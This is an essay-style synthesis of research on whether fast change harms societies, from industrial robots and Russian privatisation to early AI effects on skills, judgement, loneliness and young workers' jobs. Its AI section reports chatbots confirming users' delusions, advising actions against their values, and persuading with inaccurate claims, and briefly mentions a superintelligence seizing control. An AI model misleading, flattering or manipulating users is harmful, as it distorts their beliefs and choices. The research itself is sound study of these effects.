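In *Death by Robots?* (2022), Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani compared parts of the United States whose industries were more and less exposed to industrial robots between 1993 and 2007. Economic decline might itself lead local firms to install robots, so they predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. They attribute about 12 per cent of the rise in drug overdose deaths among working-age adults to automation.

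Robots did more harm in states with weaker safety nets and in places where doctors prescribed more opioids. State policy may also affect mortality independently of automation. *U.S. state policy contexts and mortality of working-age adults* compares death rates from 1999 to 2019 with state policies in eight areas. It finds lower mortality in states with more liberal policies on labour, taxes, tobacco and guns, though these states differ in many other ways. Robots may also cause non-fatal harm. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* links their adoption to worse mental and physical health among manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, but not clearly among those in between, and job loss alone doesn't explain this pattern.

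O'Brien and his colleagues provide good evidence that automation can kill people. They can't show that slower automation would have killed fewer people, because over a fixed period a place that installs more robots also installs them faster.

### Russia after communism

The closest test of how speed affects a transition comes from the early 1990s, when the governments of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union sold or gave away state companies, some much faster than others. The change was institutional rather than technological, but many workers lost the job and the way of life they had prepared for.

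In Russia, the annual death rate rose from 11 to nearly 15.5 per 1,000 people between 1990 and 1994, and male life expectancy fell by almost seven years, to 57.6. Working-age men suffered most. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that premature deaths among Russian men rose 68 per cent over those four years, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* reports ten million excess deaths across Europe's former communist countries between 1990 and 2000, and lists acute psychological stress among the main causes.

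In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed rapid privatisation for the rise in deaths. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state companies within two years. Using data from 1989 to 2002, and adjusting for income, trade reform and other differences, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in the death rate of men aged 15 to 59. Male unemployment also rose sharply. In countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a union, church or club, the death rate rose by only 3.4 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

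The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce this result in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They concentrated on the former Soviet Union, because the correlation did not appear in central and eastern Europe, and made three changes:

- They recoded mass privatisation to match the published definition, which the original data did not follow.
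- They allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect deaths.
- They adjusted for each country's long-term mortality trend.

Any one of these changes weakened the correlation substantially, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and the adjustment for trends, privatisation even appeared to lower mortality. In *Did Post-communist Privatization Increase Mortality?*, Earle and Gehlbach (2011) also found no effect across Russian regions and little evidence that privatisation killed people by putting them out of work. In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) also rejected the claim that it raised mortality.

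Comparing countries may not settle this, because they differ in so many ways. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of the towns, the main employer moved at least 90 per cent of its shares into private hands within two years. In the other ten, which had been similar in population, income, health care and mortality, the main employer privatised less than half of its shares in any two years. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, working-age men had died at a 13 per cent higher rate in the rapidly privatised towns than in the others, after adjustment for education, drinking, smoking and other differences.

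The main company in these towns often supplied housing, health care, day care and holidays as well as wages. When it privatised, these services ended, and the local councils that were supposed to take them over had no money. Speed plausibly mattered because a slower sale would have given the councils longer to prepare.

But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 26 per cent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Men in the same town share a hospital and an employer, so 12,000 men in 20 towns provide much less information about privatisation than 12,000 men each from a different town would. The survey also relied on people remembering their relatives' habits two decades later.

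### The vodka explanation

The rival explanation starts with Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985–1988 campaign against alcohol. His government cut production, raised prices by about a quarter in each of the first two years and banned shops from selling vodka before 2 p.m. on working days. Official alcohol sales fell by more than half. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, argue that the campaign saved many heavy drinkers who then died because it ended. Drinking also returned to the levels that had been pushing up Russian death rates since the 1960s.

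They tested this by comparing 77 regions. If the campaign mattered, deaths should have fallen most in the regions that drank most before 1985, and then risen most there in the 1990s. Both happened, and adjusting for local income, employment and privatisation made little difference. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, which had no such campaign, had very different mortality patterns. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the campaign prevented about 1.6 million deaths and that its end led to 2.15 million excess deaths between 1992 and 1995.

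That estimate has a wide margin of error and is probably a good deal too high. Deaths in those four years exceeded the 1989 level by about 2.11 million. If the estimate were right, the end of the campaign would account for slightly more than all of these extra deaths, leaving none to be explained by unemployment, stress or failing hospitals.

In *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (2021), Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues found that the result depends on 18 regions in Siberia and the Far East, home to about a fifth of Russians. In the rest of the country, heavy-drinking regions had the predicted excess deaths only in 1994 and 1995. They also note that the death rate of Hungarians aged 35 to 39 was 45 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1988, although Hungary had never had an anti-alcohol campaign. When they added measures of alcohol policy to the comparison of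 20 towns, fast privatisation was still associated with higher mortality.

This criticism also has a weakness. The researchers chose the 18 regions partly by checking which ones most influenced the result, and removing the strongest supporting evidence will shrink almost any finding. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original privatisation studies. The two years in which the alcohol explanation still worked were the worst of the crisis.

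Both sides accept that drink killed many of these men but disagree about why they drank. The two explanations are compatible, since vodka became easy to get just as people were losing their jobs and savings. Even if the speed of privatisation accounts for the whole 13 per cent difference between the towns, that is far less than the 68 per cent rise in premature deaths among Russian men, so a slower pace would not have prevented most of the crisis. But prices, trade and the Soviet state itself changed abruptly everywhere in Russia, so comparisons between Russian towns cannot measure the harm from those changes.

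### Threshing machines and radical-right votes

Until the 19th century, English farm labourers earned much of their winter income by threshing, or beating the grain out of the straw by hand. In 1830 labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and demanded higher pay in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to identify the parishes that had the machines, and found that those parishes were about twice as likely to riot.

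Farmers might have bought machines because their labourers were already troublesome, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. The machines worked best on wheat, which grows well on heavy soil, so soil affected who bought a machine but did not depend on the labourers' mood. Parishes with heavy soil also had more riots. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work, and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals.

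The speed of mechanization explains little about the Swing riots of 1830, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Andrew Meikle built his threshing machine in 1786, more than forty years before the riots, which broke out after bad harvests. The courts hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia, but political order survived. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that people living near the riots became more likely to support parliamentary reform, which Parliament passed in 1832.

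Industrial robots have had a milder political effect. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job does not reliably show how robots affected them, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. The researchers therefore used each person's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs they would probably have held before the robots came. They combined this estimate with how easily robots could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

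More exposed people were more dissatisfied with politics and more likely to vote for the radical right, even after the study adjusted for attitudes to immigration and exposure to trade. Voting for the radical right is a normal use of democracy, even if many people regret such votes. It is evidence of social degradation only if the winning party goes on to weaken courts or elections. The study did not examine whether this happened.

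### Radio and Facebook

German democracy collapsed while radio, then a new medium, was spreading. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues used the position and power of transmitters and the shape of the land to calculate how well each area could receive radio. They then compared Nazi support in areas with good and bad reception.

At first, radio worked against the Nazis. In 1929 the German government began broadcasting pro-government political news. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in 1930, but more slowly where people could hear the broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, radio was winning votes for the Nazis. It later helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities,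 mostly in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. The propaganda had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

The same transmitters thus had opposite effects within five weeks of a change of government. Germans had been buying radios for years, and slower adoption would have reduced exposure to both kinds of broadcast. The danger came from the speed of the takeover, because a central network let a new government change what millions of people heard almost at once.

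Private companies controlled the spread of social media. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to compare students at colleges that had just received Facebook with those at colleges that did not yet have it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. The harm grew the longer a college had Facebook, so students did not quickly get used to it. The main reason seems to have been that students compared themselves unfavourably with other people.

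These students used a simple website on a computer, without today's recommendation systems, and the data cover only a few years. The study shows harm to a whole age group on campus, but not how long it lasted. All the colleges adopted Facebook too quickly for anyone to test a slow introduction.

### Meiji Japan

Fast change does not always damage political order. Japan held together after 1868, when a group of samurai (members of the hereditary warrior class) overthrew the shogun in the name of the Meiji emperor. In 1871 the new government abolished more than 250 domains and replaced their lords with appointed governors. It announced compulsory schooling in 1872, and conscription and a national land tax in 1873. In 1876 it replaced the samurai's stipends with government bonds and banned most samurai from carrying swords. By the early 1900s, over 90 per cent of children were enrolled in primary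 school, up from 28 per cent in 1873, and Japan had a constitution, a parliament and an army that had defeated China.

Many people resisted. In 1873 peasants who called conscription a "blood tax" burned schools, and rioters in what is now Okayama murdered members of an outcaste community that the government had just made legally equal. Large protests against the land tax followed in 1876, and within weeks the government cut it from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the land's value. In 1877 tens of thousands of former samurai rebelled in Satsuma, the south-western domain that had helped bring the government to power. The new conscript army took about eight months to defeat them.

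The government printed money to pay for that war, and prices soared. From 1881 it reversed this policy so sharply that the price of rice roughly halved, and many indebted farmers lost their land. Thousands of them took up arms in Chichibu, north-west of Tokyo, in 1884. Cholera, which came in through the newly opened ports, killed more than 100,000 people in 1879 and again in 1886.

So a fast transition can strengthen a state while ruining many of the people in it. Japan's government held together partly because it built an army and a tax system early, paid the samurai some compensation, and made concessions on the land tax when it had to. King Amanullah of Afghanistan tried to modernise his country quickly in the 1920s with a weak army and little revenue, and a revolt drove him from the throne in 1929. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a government's initial strength matters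 at least as much as the speed of its reforms. Both governments also chose their reforms, whereas a government has much less control over the timing of a technology that spreads through private firms.

### Telling speed apart from other causes

Apart from the telephone changeovers, only the Russian studies come close to comparing fast and slow versions of the same change. They suggest that speed has a modest effect, but this is still disputed.

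Other causes would produce different patterns of harm. If crowding is the cause, the harm should continue after a town stops growing and fall once it has clean water. If poverty is the cause, the same machine should do more harm to people with nothing to fall back on, as it did in the enclosed English parishes. If policy matters, places with different policies should fare differently after a similar shock. In *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues compared Hungarian and Russian towns and found that Hungary lost more industrial jobs, but that its social and economic policies offset some of the damage.

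Speed probably does most of its harm in combination with these other causes. In the Russian company towns, support ended before anyone could replace it. A quick sale might have done much less damage if the councils had already been running the clinics and housing. If nobody had ever taken over the funding, selling slowly would only have postponed the damage. Step 3 of the argument for danger therefore narrows to the claim that fast change does lasting harm when it removes something people depend on before a substitute works.

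### How the harms ended

The population's health eventually recovered from most of the damage, but only after people had died from it. In Manchester, deaths before the age of five fell from 242 per 1,000 one-year-olds in the 1860s to 178 in the 1890s. Towns borrowed to build sewers and waterworks, and an 1875 law made local authorities across England and Wales responsible for sanitation. Historians still argue over how much sanitation, better food and milder scarlet fever each contributed to the improvement. Life expectancy in cities remained lower than in the countryside until the 1930s.

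Russia took less time but had a relapse. Deaths fell after 1994, then rose again until 2003, when the death rate reached 16.4 per 1,000, higher than at the first peak. Mortality then fell across the country during the economic growth of the 2000s, as *Preventable mortality in the Russian Federation* notes. The government tightened alcohol controls from 2006, and the World Health Organization estimates that consumption fell by 43 per cent between 2003 and 2016. The recovery fits both explanations of the crisis, because Russians became richer and drank less at the same time.

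Political harms ended quickly only where the people affected could still put pressure on the government. Japanese farmers got their tax cut within weeks because the government feared they would join the samurai. In Nazi Germany, nobody inside the country could vote the government out or broadcast against it, and Nazi rule ended only when foreign armies defeated it in 1945.

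## Signs of social harm from AI so far

ChatGPT has been available for about four years, which is too short for the kind of record historians have of industrial towns or Russian privatisation. Researchers have instead looked for early signs of harm among people who already use AI. They have tested whether doctors and programmers lose skills, whether chatbots distort people's judgement or weaken their ties to others, and whether young workers find fewer jobs. Most of the studies cover a few weeks or months, which is long enough to detect the start of social degradation but too short to establish it, because social degradation is lasting by definition.

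### Skills

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths, some of which can turn into cancer, and AI software can now mark anything suspicious on the video. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how experienced doctors performed without this software after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived in late 2021 and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

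The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so the time of year or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors between 2021 and 2025 as they worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

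| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the doctors stopped using it, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for patients' age and other differences. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

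Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. But a hospital that buys the software will normally keep using it. Its doctors will work unaided mainly when the software fails, and they will then be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Patients may still benefit overall. Randomised trials have repeatedly found that doctors detect more growths with AI, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. However, many of the extra growths are tiny, and nobody yet knows whether finding them prevents deaths.

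Beginners risk never acquiring the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did nearly as well on the quiz as the people without AI, while those who let it write the code learned least.

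One short session can't show whether the AI users would have caught up with practice, and the assistant they used is now old. Today's coding agents can write whole programs, which gives beginners less reason to read the code, but a good explanation from a newer model might teach them more.

AI can improve skills too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggested replies from a tool based on GPT-3. Those with the tool solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the gain was much larger among newer workers. When the tool broke down, people who had used it for a while still worked faster than before they got it. They may have learned from it because they had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

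### Judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people let a chatbot override their own judgement. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person believes false things, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

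The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they rated each conversation's potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Distortion of a user's view of reality is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot. Distortion of values is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI, and distortion of actions is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

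One study analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude models in one week of December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The most common severe problem was severe distortion of reality, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software, the most common subject.

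Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Some sent partners or relatives messages the AI had drafted, then told the AI, "it wasn't me".

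These rates are rough. Over 95 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate". The paper also did not compare AI with other sources of advice, such as friends or horoscopes, which can mislead people too. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, although their findings do not reflect well on the company's models.

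The study's biggest gap is that it counts conversations rather than people. If severe distortion of reality were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had three a day would encounter it about once every 14 months. But it may be concentrated among people in crisis, in which case most users would never encounter it and a few would encounter it repeatedly. This seems more likely, because users in distress had much higher rates of potential harm.

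The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially from about June 2025, both overall and within the riskiest subjects. But the rise may reflect a change in the kind of people who leave ratings. For instance, if better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and troubling conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

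Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse. In one test, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer chose among possible replies. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so this kind of training may not cause the problem, but it doesn't seem to remove it either.

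Other people can also use AI to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. The persuaders included elite debaters, professional fundraisers and models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

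AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

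Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The effects of repeated conversations might last longer, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that. Their participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time.

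Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that people who accepted a conspiracy theory believed it about a fifth less after a conversation with GPT-4, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is evidence that AI can change opinions, but a change is harmful only if the new opinion is worse than the old one. The same ability can spread a false belief or correct one, depending on who sets the chatbot's goal.

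### Social ties

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level.

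But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot did no harm. The features that the researchers assigned at random changed loneliness by only a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. Since everyone in the trial had a chatbot, either change could have come from something else, such as the season.

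A later trial included people who didn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more, but they had also wanted company more to begin with. A trial this small could miss a modest effect, and ten minutes a day is far less than the hours some people spend with a companion app.

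*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and that users' reduced contact with other people helped explain the link. However, only 439 users answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If some people stopped because their lives had improved, those who stayed would look worse off whether or not the app had hurt them.

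Chatbots designed for therapy have better evidence in their favour. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, reports that trials of these chatbots found short-term relief of symptoms, though results vary and many early studies were small. According to the review, dependence on companion chatbots and the replacement of human contact have been documented in some groups of users but not measured across a population.

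### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest study of AI's possible effects on young workers, uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million Americans a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the highest-ranked two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the highest-ranked occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and older workers had no comparable gap.

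Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. In jobs where they use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, who may be benefiting from AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that jobs require, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. They also find no sign of job losses across the economy.

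Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. Managers may prefer not to hire trainees for remote jobs because trainees need someone nearby to ask. Using data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, they find that junior hiring fell most in jobs that people can do from home. These are largely the same jobs that AI can do. When they estimate both effects together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

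Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and that it was still widening in 2026. The continued widening is weaker evidence than it looks. If firms cut their yearly intake of trainees in 2022 and never restored it, the number of young employees would keep falling for several years as the earlier, larger intakes grew older. That could happen whatever caused the first cut, even if hiring didn't change again.

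The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because few jobs are exposed to only one of them. An accountant can work from home and use AI, while a nurse on a ward can't work from home and AI can't do most of the job. Remote work and AI may also interact. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior office jobs into the written, self-contained tasks that AI handles best. On present evidence, young people's prospects in these occupations have worsened, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI.

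The young people who miss out on these jobs may find others, as the women who would once have become telephone operators did. In the payroll records, though, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2 per cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older group had grown. The records cover only a fixed set of mostly larger firms, and some young people may have found work elsewhere.

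### How small harms could add up

None of these harms would bring down a society by itself, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that together such harms could. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, from an accumulative one, in which AI contributes to many separate problems, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. Together these problems weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

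The colonoscopy figures illustrate how damage of this kind might stay hidden. Suppose a hospital's software fails on one day in a hundred, and its doctors' unaided detection rate has dropped by 6 percentage points. Averaged over the year, the loss is 0.06 points. The software's benefits on the other days could easily outweigh that, so the hospital's annual figures could still improve. But if a cyberattack disabled the software in every hospital for three months, patients everywhere would face the full 6-point loss.

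The attack would do more damage in a country that had trained few young engineers for a decade, because fewer people could repair the systems. It would do still more if citizens couldn't agree on which reports of it were true. Harms can also make each other worse in one person's life. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice has one fewer person to ask whether the next piece of advice is sensible.

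Harms can accumulate only if they last until the next ones arrive and if they weaken things that society needs in the same emergency. The evidence for this is thin. Most of the persuasive effect faded within a year, and doctors may regain their skill if they stop using the software. The gap in young people's employment has grown, but remote work may explain much of it. Researchers have measured effects on individuals and particular groups, but a general decline across society, and especially the interaction between harms that Kasirzadeh's argument depends on, remains a conjecture. Jedlička also objects that she leaves out the resistance such harms would provoke.

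### What would reveal a general decline

Hospitals, airlines and software firms could measure loss of skill by regularly testing a random selection of staff without AI and comparing them with staff who rarely use it. Ordinary performance statistics can't measure this loss, because people usually work with AI switched on. The tests would also measure how well an organisation would cope if its AI failed.

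Surveys of the whole population need a baseline from before AI spread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested adults' literacy in 2022 and 2023 and found that over the previous decade it had improved only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or fallen in the other countries. Hardly any of that can be due to chatbots, so a further fall in the next round would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The fall would have to be steeper than before, and steepest among the people, firms or regions that used AI most.

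Studies of how AI affects loneliness and judgement need to follow people for years, rather than analyse conversations or last only weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a trial with 2,028 British adults, randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, but it lasted only four weeks, with five to ten minutes of conversation each weekday. Companies could provide stronger evidence by releasing new features to randomly chosen groups at different times and letting outside researchers compare the groups. Researchers could make a similar comparison for Facebook because it happened to spread gradually across colleges, but ChatGPT opened to most of the world on the same day.

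The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed records of which workplaces have adopted AI, so that researchers can separate AI's effect from that of remote work. Researchers would also need to follow the same young people as they age. Someone who starts a career at 27 instead of 23 has lost four years of pay and training, which is a serious but limited harm. If people who were 22 in 2023 are still behind at 35, and the next group is further behind at the same age, that would be much stronger evidence of lasting decline than a gap among 22- to 25-year-olds in any single year.

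## How people would earn a living beside human-level AI

A 22-year-old who doesn't get a first job in one field can train for another, as long as other work still pays enough to live on. Human-level AI could remove that option even if it never became better than people at anything.

The lawyer in the earlier example had to compete with a program that its owner could copy overnight. Each copy can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 1,900, so one copy can do the work of four or five equally skilled people. The lawyer is as skilled as ever, but the fee depended on that skill being scarce, and it no longer is.

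### What an hour of human work would sell for

Economists have a standard reply, which goes back to David Ricardo in the early 19th century. Someone who is worse than a trading partner at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, which is their comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of AI time costs $1:

| | Widgets per hour | Reports per hour | Widgets given up per report |
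|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Suppose AI is 50 times as productive as a person at making widgets but only 12.5 times as productive at writing reports. People would still have work writing reports, where their disadvantage is smaller. But if anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like for $1 each, and AI writes 50 reports an hour, a report can't sell for more than $0.02. A person who writes four an hour would earn at most $0.08 an hour.

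An hour's wage of eight cents buys eight widgets, because widgets are cheap too, while a person working alone could make only two in that time. But the wage buys little of anything that AI doesn't make cheaper. If a meal still costs $2 because it needs land and energy, the report writer has to work 25 hours to buy one.

Scarce computing would raise the wage. AI takes 0.08 of an hour to produce the four reports a person produces in an hour, so an hour of human work is worth up to 8 per cent of the price of an AI hour. If other uses of computing push that price up to $250, a report costs $5 to produce with AI, and a person can earn $20 an hour. If the meal still costs $2, a person can buy it with six minutes' work. But such a high price would encourage manufacturers to build more computers, and the wage would fall as they did.

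A preference for human service could raise pay even if computing stayed cheap. If some customers will pay $5 for a report because a person wrote it, the writer can earn $20 an hour while AI reports sell for $0.02. The number of such customers limits how many people can earn a living this way, and the customers need an income too. Restrepo (*We Won't be Missed*, 2025) doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, never tires and is always available, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human.

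### Wages in two models of full automation

The example takes the price of an AI hour as given. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change across the whole economy as automation spreads. The model divides all work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. Automation raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds displaced workers into fewer tasks.

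Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does equally well at an automated task. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them only if

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this advantage disappears once machines can do ten elevenths (91 per cent) of all tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with these quantities, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent. Only people can still do the last 9 per cent of tasks, but too many of them are competing for that work.

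Investment works in the other direction, because more capital makes labour scarcer by comparison. The result therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
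| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

"Collapse" here means that, with the model's parameters, wages settle nearly two thirds below their starting level. In the two AGI scenarios, wages stay at that level while output grows by 18 per cent a year, so labour's share of income halves about every four years. Korinek and Suh took the figures of 5 and 20 years from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the scenarios illustrate what would follow if he was right.

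In their formulas, with the same parameters, if the hardest tasks always remain beyond machines, wages grow fastest in the long run when firms automate 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At 18 per cent wages stop growing, and at any higher rate they collapse. If machines can come to do every task, slower automation only postpones the fall in wages.

Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. If AI also does research, rising productivity can raise everyone's wages, including those of people whom machines could replace. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. When minerals account for 10 per cent of income, the fall begins after about ten years. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't combine them in one model.

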